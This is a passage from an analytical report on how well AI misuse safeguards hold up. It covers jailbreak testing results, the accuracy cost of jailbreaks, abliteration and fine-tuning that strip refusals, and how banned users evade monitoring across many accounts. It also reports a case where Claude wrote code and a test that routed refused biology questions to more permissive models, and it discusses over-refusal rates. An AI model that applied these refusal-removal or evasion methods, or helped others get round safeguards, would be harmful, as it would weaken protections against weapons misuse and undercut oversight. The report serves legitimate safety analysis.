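Tests of the whole system are more informative because they include the classifiers. Four private organisations attacked Astra with more help from OpenAI than ordinary users get, including feedback on which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to unlock forbidden behaviour and leave the model able to do the task well. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, and the company added protections against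 them. Few outsiders could mount a similar search, because OpenAI's staff could see the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, and one part of the automated search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. Still, OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and aims to make them expensive to find.

SecureBio, an organisation that tests biological safeguards, measured how Astra handled harmful and harmless requests without searching for jailbreaks. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests that it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. The stricter system therefore turned away almost one in twenty legitimate requests in this test, where its predecessor had turned away one in a hundred, and it still let through about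 a sixth of those it should have refused. (SecureBio noted when it tested the earlier model that answers which are not refusals vary a great deal in how risky they are.)

Anthropic has faced the same trade-off with its cybersecurity classifiers. When it put Claude Fable 5 back into service in 2026, Anthropic said the model's classifiers have a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that they block in case some turn out to be dangerous. It had made this margin wider than for earlier models, knowing that this would block more legitimate work. Its next large release, Claude Opus 5, had less restrictive classifiers. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the share of tasks that set off the classifiers on one benchmark fell from 42% to 5%, with little change in the company's measures of resistance to attack.

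Some of that drop may reflect a change in the rules. According to the security company NeuralTrust, Opus 5 lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, because developers need to find flaws in their own programs. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which software usually reaches users, because attackers have more use for that. This change makes the model more useful to defenders, but an attacker who has the source code also no longer needs a jailbreak to search it for vulnerabilities.

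### Subjects with thinner protection

Most of the strong results above concern biological and chemical weapons or serious cyberattacks. People who plan violence also need help with many other things, and Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure how much of that help models give. In the 2026 pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, it graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models. The requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse the organisation had listed. Each test was a single question with no jailbreak or second attempt, so the pilot measured what people could get with almost no effort.

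Almost a third of the answers gave meaningful uplift, which the organisation defines as help beyond what a person could put together from ordinary public sources. The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases they opened with a refusal or a warning but then supplied the content, so a simple count of refusals could overstate the protection. The models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose, and with 42% when the same requests stated a research purpose.

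The models refused most often on subjects where developers had most obviously expected misuse. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and running autonomous operations. This fits the institute's finding that safeguards vary by subject, although the institute timed experts trying to break a model, while the pilot counted how often models complied when simply asked.

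The headline figure is a poor guide to hosted models, because only four of the 27 models were closed and two of the open-weight models had already lost their refusals. The closed models were not consistently safer or less safe than the open-weight ones. The two safest models in the pilot were Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. With so few closed models and only a sixth of the listed misuses tested, the pilot is too small to give a reliable rate for hosted models as a group. It does show that strong protection against questions about weapons can exist alongside weak protection against the more routine work of planning an attack.

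### Why a viral jailbreak and a strong system card can both be accurate

After a company publishes a system card with reassuring test results, somebody often posts a screenshot of the new model producing something awful. Davies remarks that jailbreaking looks very easy on social media and very hard in some company papers. Both accounts can be right, because they usually describe different tests of the same model.

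System cards and jailbreak screenshots most often differ in the subject they cover. The institute's experts took five hours to jailbreak one model on biology and ten minutes on other harmful subjects. That model's system card could have reported impressive results on biology even if an embarrassing screenshot appeared online on the day of its release. The screenshot might show the model producing abusive text, for example, which would cast no doubt on the biology results.

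Jailbreaks also differ in how many questions they work on. One bad answer is enough for a viral post, whereas the tests in this section looked for attacks that work on most or all of a set of questions. In Anthropic's first bounty programme, participants extracted some harmful information, but nobody got answers to all ten questions. A participant could therefore have truthfully announced a successful jailbreak while Anthropic reported, also truthfully, that nobody had found a universal one.

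Companies also choose what counts as a serious finding. The four organisations that attacked Astra reported nothing that met OpenAI's criteria, but they may have found lesser jailbreaks. Anthropic has proposed a common scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks to make such claims easier to compare. It rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A jailbreak that has been widely shared online scores highly for availability, but it gets the lowest overall rating if it gives attackers nothing they didn't already have.

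Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw first would have been very serious. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. The company's scale is only a draft, and it lets the developer raise a score but not lower it. By the same method of comparison, a jailbreak adds less to what attackers can do if an open-weight model can already do what the jailbreak unlocks and anyone can remove that model's refusals.

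## How capable is the model the user ends up with?

A compliance rate measures the share of requests a model answers, but the answers can be bad. Young cites two experiments in which compliance did not ensure competence. In one, deleting a refusal direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, while its score on a set of security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In the other, altered coding models complied when researchers asked them to plant vulnerabilities in software, but the models' size limited how often they succeeded.

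The model's final capability depends on how capable it was originally and how much the jailbreak or alteration weakens it. For a local copy, the hardware also matters.

### Ability lost through jailbreaks

The quality of a jailbroken answer is hard to measure. Judging instructions for a weapon takes an expert, and outsiders seldom have a version of the model without safeguards for comparison. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems in *The Jailbreak Tax* by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions about biology or mathematics, got past the refusals with eight kinds of attack, and graded the answers.

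Researchers couldn't retrain Claude 3.5 Haiku, a hosted model, so they reworded school maths problems to be about things like bombs, without changing the arithmetic, so that its safety training would make it refuse. To check whether the strange wording itself confused the model, they compared the results with versions about unicorns and magic potions.

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's original accuracy that disappears:

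jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy

The second accuracy covers only the questions that the jailbroken model answers, so a jailbreak that rarely works can still have a low tax if those answers are good.

The 70-billion-parameter Llama originally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems. The most damaging attack, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies, reduced that score by 91%, to about 8%. The wrong answers can look convincing. In a problem about the difference between two smugglers' pay, one jailbroken model showed detailed working but answered 7 kilograms instead of 20.

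Other attacks reduced accuracy much less. Filling the conversation with examples of an assistant complying largely preserved accuracy, but it got past the Llama model's refusals on the biology questions less than a fifth of the time. Fine-tuning, which the study counts as a jailbreak, also reduced accuracy only slightly. On Claude, two attacks got answers to more than 99% of the problems, and the largest loss of accuracy from any attack was 26%.

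Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often an attack worked and how much it reduced the model's accuracy. Larger models did not lose less accuracy, and harder problems did not consistently increase the loss, though the rewriting attack removed more than 80% of the model's accuracy on the hardest competition maths.

### Why the UK institute found so little loss

The universal jailbreaks found by the UK AI Security Institute caused almost no loss of accuracy, whereas Nikolić and colleagues reported a loss of 91%. These results are compatible because the two teams measured different things. Nikolić and colleagues tested existing attacks, including bad ones, and recorded the loss from each. The institute's experts searched for an attack that worked well on a particular system and reported results for the attacks they ended up with.

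The attacks in the study that most degraded the model's answers were also automated. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrote the prompts. The researchers told it not to change the question, but it surrounded the question with emotional appeals and fictional scenarios. A skilled person can notice that the answers are getting worse and try something else. The study's best attacks reduced capability little or not at all, which agrees with the institute's result.

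The earlier studies that Nikolić and colleagues review are similarly divided. One team found that jailbreak wording lowered scores on a general-knowledge test, while another tested a single jailbreak on multi-step tasks and found little loss of capability.

A jailbreak apparently doesn't have to make a model less capable, but many do. Someone who is expert at jailbreaking will probably lose little capability. Someone who copies a jailbreak from the internet may lose a lot without knowing it, because an attack's success is almost no evidence that the answers are right. A person who already understands the subject can check them, but a novice, who needs the help most, usually can't.

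The study's models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle convoluted requests better. But the larger models in the study showed no advantage over the smaller ones, which is a reason not to assume that newer models will improve.

### Ability lost through abliteration

Abliteration changes the weights, so any damage affects every answer, including those to harmless questions. Researchers can therefore measure the damage with ordinary tests. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) gives scores for six models on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. As a control, the researchers also deleted a random direction from each model. The table shows each original model's percentage of correct answers and how many percentage points it gained or lost after each deletion.

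| Model | Original score | Change, refusal direction deleted | Change, random direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 69.4 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.8 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 74.7 | −2.1 | +0.1 |

Only one model lost more than a fraction of a point, and four scored slightly higher after the change. Multiple-choice knowledge is easy to preserve, though, because the model only has to pick a letter.

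Tests that require several steps of reasoning are more sensitive to the removal of refusals. An earlier study, *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025), compared four tools on models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. Changes in school maths scores ranged from a gain of 1.5 percentage points to a loss of 18.8 (from about 71% to 52%), depending on the tool and the model. Young suggests that maths suffers most because a small disturbance early in a calculation can spoil every later step. Large losses were not typical, however. For two of the tools, the average loss was less than a third of a point across the three models for which he had full comparisons.

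Young's 2026 study, which tested how well refusal removal works on newer models, also measured how it affected their capabilities. He gave 42 altered models five tests covering knowledge, reasoning, following instructions and programming. The average change per model ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9, and he treats differences of one or two points on a single test as noise. Scores on individual tests sometimes fell further; one altered OLMo 2 lost 13.2 points on a programming test.

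Young also tried a modified deletion method that removed more of the refusals from four models. On Gemma 4, it cut the share of refused requests by a further 20 points, but the model's average score fell by 21.4 points and its score on one programming test fell by 53. Pushing hard for full compliance can therefore severely damage a model. Even so, the model stayed within the limit Young had set on the quick measure of damage that such tools use while searching for a good result.

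A patient person can avoid the trade-off between removing refusals and preserving capability. The four published models that refused less than Young's own best versions all kept average scores within a point of the originals. Nearly all the altered models also refused fewer harmless requests than before, which made them more useful in that respect.

Crude fine-tuning can do more damage than abliteration. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, fine-tuned Llama 3 models on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, but an automatic judge rated their free-form answers to trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points lower. The loss was smaller in larger models, and abliteration hardly affected the ratings.

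### Changes that ability tests miss

A model can keep its test scores and still behave differently on tasks unrelated to refusals. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) looked for such changes in share price predictions. It compared a Gemma 4 model and a Qwen3 model with an abliterated version of each from the same publisher. The four models predicted whether the shares of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall in the coming week. Each model made five predictions per company per week for 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 predictions across the four models.

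He chose the task because short-term share prices are close to random. If an altered model predicted more rises from the same evidence, the difference would reflect its inclinations rather than its knowledge. The original models never refused to make a prediction, so any change was a side effect of removing refusals.

Both altered models were more optimistic than the originals, with Gemma predicting a rise 12.2 percentage points more often and Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when instructed to criticise their own decisions. Stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma (by 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1) and rose clearly in Qwen (by 0.109). None of the four models showed any skill at picking shares.

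Lost ability probably doesn't explain the shift toward optimism. The altered Qwen gave more optimistic answers than the original, even though both followed the instructions equally well. The altered Gemma was slightly less likely than the original to name a specific event that would change its answer.

This is a draft by an independent researcher who tested one kind of decision with two pairs of models. Of his three preregistered predictions, only the one about optimism held up as planned. But he was unusually careful about the comparison, and threw away a complete run after discovering that one altered model came with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions. People who download such a model could have the same problem and blame the alteration, or not notice it at all.

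A shift like this may not matter much to someone who wants answers to questions. It matters more to someone who lets the model make decisions for them, because a model that has become more optimistic may underestimate the chance that a plan will fail.

### What removing refusals reveals

Abliteration and careful fine-tuning leave most of a model's ability intact, so the danger of an altered model depends mainly on what the original knew. Tests of the original can fail to reveal how much it knows, because a model that refuses every dangerous question gives the same results whether it knows a little or a lot. Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI built their toolkit to measure the difference.

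They call their measure effective dangerous capability:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The toolkit measures accuracy with a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them, and the toolkit records the model's most likely choice even if the model would have refused to answer. The compliance rate comes from a separate set of openly dangerous questions. The safety gap is the difference between the model's effective dangerous capability before and after somebody removes its refusals.

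The smallest Llama 3 model in the study, with 1 billion parameters, got about 55% of the knowledge questions right, and the largest, with 405 billion, got about 85% right. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, and the altered ones complied with up to 95%. As an illustration, the table applies the 5% and 95% limits to both the smallest and largest models, though actual compliance varied from model to model.

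| | 1 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Before removal (compliance 0.05) | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| After removal (compliance 0.95) | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Safety gap | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Before their refusals are removed, a smaller and a larger model look almost equally harmless. Afterwards the larger one scores far higher on dangerous capabilities, entirely because of its greater knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap between scores before and after removal grew with model size in both families they tested, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A developer who tests only the version with refusals could therefore release increasingly capable models without seeing any increase in danger.

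The measure probably understates how much model size matters. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right. After a standard correction for guessing, the small model's accuracy falls to 0.40 and the large model's to 0.80. By that estimate, the large model can answer about twice as many questions without guessing.

In other ways the measure may exaggerate the danger. It multiplies results from two different sets of questions and assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones. If the model is less accurate on the dangerous ones, the product is too high. Choosing the right option is also much easier than guiding somebody through laboratory work. The researchers call the measure a proxy. A direct test would need dangerous questions with expert answers, which they could not find and which would be risky to publish.

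### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, its researchers removed the refusals and also tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialised training data and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

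The researchers began with the easier step, removing refusals, by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model's scores on general tests held up. They then trained it to research biological questions on the web, using material that included expert datasets and laboratory protocols in which they had planted errors for it to find.

The study compared the result with o3, a hosted OpenAI model. For the biology tests, it used a version of o3 without refusals to represent the best an attacker could get by jailbreaking o3. The study therefore comes close to directly comparing an open-weight model modified by a very well-funded attacker with a perfectly jailbroken hosted model.

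On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the rest. On four tests run with SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average. The altered model beat the expert benchmark for long written answers about biological threats, where the released version had scored zero because it refused to answer. But it remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness.

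Further training added very little in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the test questions, so removing its refusals gained nothing. The researchers trained it on 264 security puzzles like those in hacking competitions, and its score on professional-level puzzles rose by an amount that could be due to chance. In simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, neither gpt-oss nor o3 ever succeeded without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, trouble using tools or abandoning approaches that were working, and had little to do with security knowledge.

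Repeated attempts would help only up to a point. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but on a live system, so many failures would probably expose the attacker.

Among the open-weight models compared, the altered gpt-oss was usually the best at biology. On SecureBio's tests, it beat a version of DeepSeek R1 with web access by three to five points. Its real lead was probably smaller, because the researchers had fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but tested the other models as released. They concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do with open-weight models in biology.

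OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and found that even the altered model did not reach "High" capability, the level at which it would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it had better training tools than almost any attacker and knew the model best. Wallace and colleagues list reasons they may still have underestimated the model's capability, including small training sets and simple tools for the model to work with.

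The finding applies to one model at one time, and hosted models have become much more capable since. In 2025, OpenAI rated both o3 and gpt-oss below High in cybersecurity. A year later it rated GPT-6 Astra at Critical, the level above High. Wallace and colleagues had warned that a series of open-weight releases could reach dangerous levels of capability even if each was only slightly better than the one before, so they want developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

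### How far behind is a local copy?

A well-made alteration lowers a model's scores by a few points at most, so the bigger handicap for someone using a local copy is that the model was weaker to begin with. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of the capability lag, four to eight months, is for open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, earlier gave a range of 5 to 22 months. The range is wide because the lag depends on the test used and the models compared.

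The lag also depends on the subject. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, then among the strongest open-weight models, trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in British and American cyber tests. An attacker who wants help with a long intrusion may therefore lose more capability by using a local copy than someone who wants facts or short pieces of text.

A hosted model is more capable than the models people can run themselves only until open-weight models catch up. If the institute's range for the lag held for Astra, an open-weight equivalent would appear between January and May 2027, and people could then remove its refusals. The range describes past averages, and Astra's skill at cyberattacks may take longer to match.

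### Laptop, gaming card or server

The institute's estimate includes models that very few people can run at home. A computer has to hold all of a model's weights in fast memory to run it at a reasonable speed. Developers usually store each weight in two bytes, and users can compress it to about half a byte with some loss of quality. The table gives the memory needed for the weights alone at half a byte each, and running the model takes somewhat more.

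| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights | Smallest practical hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in Young's 2025 comparison | 7–15 billion | 3–7 GB | A good laptop |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 14 GB | One gaming card |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 35 GB | Two gaming cards |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion | 60 GB | One data-centre GPU |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 203 GB | A server with several GPUs |
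| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Several servers |

Kimi K3's download is slightly larger than the table's estimate, and holding the model in memory would take about 20 data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, or nearly 50 of the best gaming cards. Altering a model takes more memory than running it. Dombrowski and colleagues could not use their own toolkit to remove the refusals from the largest Llama 3 with eight data-centre GPUs, although that model is about a seventh of the size of Kimi K3. They had to fine-tune a compressed version separately.

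The best estimate for cheaper hardware, also from Epoch AI, is that a single top gaming card, an NVIDIA RTX 5090 costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the best in the world 6 to 12 months earlier. The comparison used tests of science and general knowledge, a combined index, and ratings based on which answers people preferred. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer. The figure is from 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, and the hosted models of 2026 may have moved further ahead of what one card can run.

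Small models look better on short tests than they would on a long project. Before Nikolić and colleagues taught their models to refuse, the Llama 3.1 model that fits on a laptop answered 69.5% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 79.2% for the 70-billion-parameter version and 82.8% for the 405-billion-parameter version. The largest model scored only about 13 points higher than the smallest, with fifty times as many parameters. But single-question tests barely measure the ability to carry a plan through many steps. Even gpt-oss, which is much too large for a typical laptop, failed in the simulated networks because it lacked that ability.

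At the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2026, Ahmad Osman predicted that in about 18 months, or by late 2027, a more efficient model running on a single card with 32 gigabytes of memory would match GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 is one of the largest open-weight models and would not fit on such a card itself. He called the forecast conservative, but it implies a longer wait than Epoch AI's figure does. If he is right, a model on one gaming card would be about a year and a half behind the large open-weight models and further behind the hosted ones.

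## What do monitoring, bans, rate limits and patches add once a jailbreak works?

Someone with an effective jailbreak for a hosted model can use a more capable model than they could run at home, but only as long as they have an account. The company can limit the account's request rate, read its prompts and responses, close it, or change the safeguards to block the jailbreak. These measures can't take back an answer the user already has, so they mainly affect people who need more than one answer.

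### After the first harmful answer

Rate limits hinder people most when they search for jailbreaks automatically or have a long task to finish, and don't affect someone with a single question. When Anthropic tested its newest classifiers, attackers sent them 198,000 queries. At a hypothetical limit of 100 requests an hour, one account would need more than eleven weeks to send that many, but a hundred accounts would need less than a day. The limit therefore does little unless the company can also stop one person from opening many accounts.

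Analysts can search stored conversations for patterns across many exchanges. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-playing service, and investigators had to look at the whole operation, not just single exchanges, to see that customers were paying to talk to a machine they thought was human.

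This kind of review requires stored conversations. Some business customers have contracts under which Anthropic stores none, an arrangement called zero data retention. Classifiers can still block these customers' requests as they arrive, but analysts can't study them later. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it made 30 days of storage a condition of using the model. This didn't change anything for consumer plans, because Anthropic already kept those conversations.

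A ban forces the user to start again with a new account. It works better if the company can also find the user's other accounts. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the Russia-based developers of an attack drone swarm, who had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. If Anthropic had banned only the ninth, the developers could still have used the other eight.

Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return. Anthropic doesn't require them of everyone, but it can require proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail to provide it. A banned user who faces such a check needs another person's documents as well as another email address.

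Monitoring, bans and rate limits act on particular accounts or groups of accounts, whereas a patch targets the jailbreak, so it also affects users the company has never noticed. But the company has to know about the jailbreak before it can patch it.

### One question or a hundred

Suppose that each harmful exchange has a 1% chance of leading the company to close the account. Someone who asks one question will get away with it 99 times out of 100. Someone who needs a hundred answers has to escape notice a hundred times in a row, and the chance of that is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 37%. In general, if the chance of detection per exchange is *p* and the task takes *n* exchanges:

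chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance of detection per exchange | One exchange | Ten exchanges | A hundred exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |

The percentages are invented, and a company would struggle to measure the real ones because it doesn't know how much misuse it misses. The formula also assumes that each exchange has the same chance of being caught, regardless of what came before. But a person who disguises one request well will probably disguise the next one well too, which makes long tasks less likely to be caught than the table suggests. Review across sessions makes them more likely to be caught, since later requests may reveal the purpose of earlier ones.

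Users can also make a ban less likely to stop them by spreading the work across accounts. If each exchange carries a 1% risk of a ban, someone who plans ten exchanges on each of ten accounts would lose about one account on average and could finish the task on the others, unless the company linked the accounts.

Detection also has to come in time. A user may get through a hundred exchanges in an afternoon. If an analyst reviews them a week later, the company can still ban the account and improve its filters, but the user has already finished.

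### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for everyone else, and the company says it had the strongest safeguards it had ever put on a model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic says its own teams, outside organisations and two governments spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak.

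Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, a task its classifiers were supposed to block in that case. In one instance, it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. The US government learned of Amazon's report, and on 12 June it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models, including that of the company's own foreign employees. The order relied on export controls, which limit what technology may go to other countries. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they connected, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

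Anthropic complied but objected. It described the bypass as narrow and close to an ordinary request to review and repair code. It also said that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic examined the report with Amazon and the government, and tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Every model tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. The order had therefore taken Fable 5 away from all its users over something that anyone could do with a downloaded open-weight model, which no order to Anthropic could restrict.

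Anthropic also trained a new classifier to block the technique. When it blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 22 days after its launch.

Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. That figure covers one known technique and doesn't show how well the classifier would block a variation designed to get past it. Anthropic acknowledges that the patch also increases the number of harmless requests blocked during routine coding and debugging.

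The claim about weaker models also deserves some caution, because Anthropic ran the tests and wanted its product back on sale. Amazon and the government had the same report and could have checked the claim. The government lifted the controls after the new classifier was ready, so we can't tell from its decision whether the claim or the classifier persuaded it.

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from every user within hours and restored it with a patch in under three weeks. Moonshot AI could not have done the same with Kimi K2.7. But this patch blocked something of little use to attackers, who had other ways to do the same work.

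### Rating a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that the company and the government had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic later worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft the scale described earlier, which scores a jailbreak on capability gained, breadth, ease of use and availability. Anthropic adds the four scores to place the jailbreak on one of five levels, from "informational" to "critical", each meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

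If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique apparently belongs on the lowest level, because it let attackers do no more than they could with their existing tools. For a jailbreak on the highest level, such as one that someone is already using to attack a power grid, the company promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, published its own scale for grading jailbreaks. It scores four similar qualities from zero to three and gives most weight to the gain in capability, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. A jailbreak that helps somebody flood a website with traffic scores low, for example, because criminals already sell that service. The forum is taking comments until 21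 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

As open-weight models improve, a given jailbreak of a given hosted model will score lower on both scales, even though the answers it produces are no less dangerous.

### Five biology cases

The fullest account of monitoring in practice is Anthropic's September 2026 threat report. It covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of biological research that could also help somebody make a weapon. One is the chikungunya grant application described at the beginning of this report. The table shows what is known about how Anthropic found each case, how long it had run, and why the researchers' intentions remained unclear.

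| Research | How Anthropic found or stopped it | How long it ran | Why intent was unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus spread more easily | A classifier blocked a grant application in May 2026, and analysts investigated | Start unknown; the operator was back within days of the ban | The applicants seemed to be civilians, but planned the work at a military institute |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Discovered in May 2026; method not given | Several weeks and thousands of messages | The results could help people recognise a dangerous natural strain or create one |
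| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Method not given; logins came through the same proxies as a banned group of accounts | A matter of days; the grant application took about an hour | The stated aim was to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help preserve or strengthen it |
| A catalogue of venom toxins and a system for designing new ones | Banned in May 2026 for use from an unsupported region | Not given | The stated aim was new medicines, but some of the targets cause paralysis |
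| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Banned in May 2026 for use from an unsupported region | Not given, but Claude helped write quarterly reports | The purpose looked mostly medical, but the researcher asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague |

The chikungunya case is the only one where we know that a blocked request started the investigation. In the two toxin cases, Anthropic's classifiers let most of the work through. The company designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds that might become medicines. The accounts broke the company's location rules, so it could close them without deciding what the research was for.

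The orthopoxvirus case shows how little time there can be to intervene. In about an hour, the user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application, including the central hypothesis, experiments, doses and statistics. The classifiers did not block it because the proposal was about weakening the virus. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. An analyst would have had to find one customer's hour of work among those messages.

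In the chikungunya case, the classifier achieved more than the ban. It blocked every exchange connected with the original requests, so the user got no help from Claude with that application. The ban delayed the operator by a few days, and within weeks the operator was developing the platform again through ordinary consumer subscriptions. Its customers, dozens of life scientists, kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention. The operator also changed the software to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if the software sent Claude a question it would refuse. Claude wrote much of this code, because the operator presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude later helped edit papers from the same chikungunya research, which described the altered viruses as having lost functions.

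The bird flu researcher, whom the classifiers had limited to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had less success. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis. Monitoring was slow in this case, but the models' weakness limited the damage.

Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, along with the exact techniques, partly because identifying the scientists, whom it does not accuse of meaning harm, could endanger them. That is a reasonable precaution, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the company interpreted the cases correctly. Most activity that looks suspicious turns out to be innocent. When the company searched 30 days of use linked to institutions of hostile states, most of the roughly 35 research projects it found were ordinary civilian science.

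### What the ban counts include

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The July edition gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many.

The ban total includes every kind of violation, such as harmful use, breaches of the ordinary terms of service and connections from unsupported countries. Its eightfold rise therefore doesn't show that dangerous use grew eightfold, or that the company became eight times better at catching it. One organisation with many fake accounts can add thousands of bans without asking a dangerous question. The study of malicious cyber activity mentioned earlier, by contrast, covered 832 banned accounts over a year.

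The appeals figures are better evidence of mistakes. Users appealed about 52,000 times in the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans, 3% of those appealed. In the next six months it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, 11% of those appealed. Appeals rose in step with bans, but a much larger share succeeded, which suggests that the newer bans caught more people who had done nothing wrong. The number of mistaken bans is probably higher than 42,000, since some people will give up or open another account instead of appealing.

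### How people get back in

The best evidence of how far an organised group can get around bans and rate limits comes from Chinese AI companies. Anthropic says several of them used fake accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data for their own models. They wanted Claude's general abilities rather than instructions for a weapon, but they faced the same account controls as anyone with worse intentions.

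Anthropic attributes the largest campaign to Alibaba. At its peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts exchanged almost 3 million messages a day with Claude. The operators used throwaway email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections that appeared to come from private homes. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

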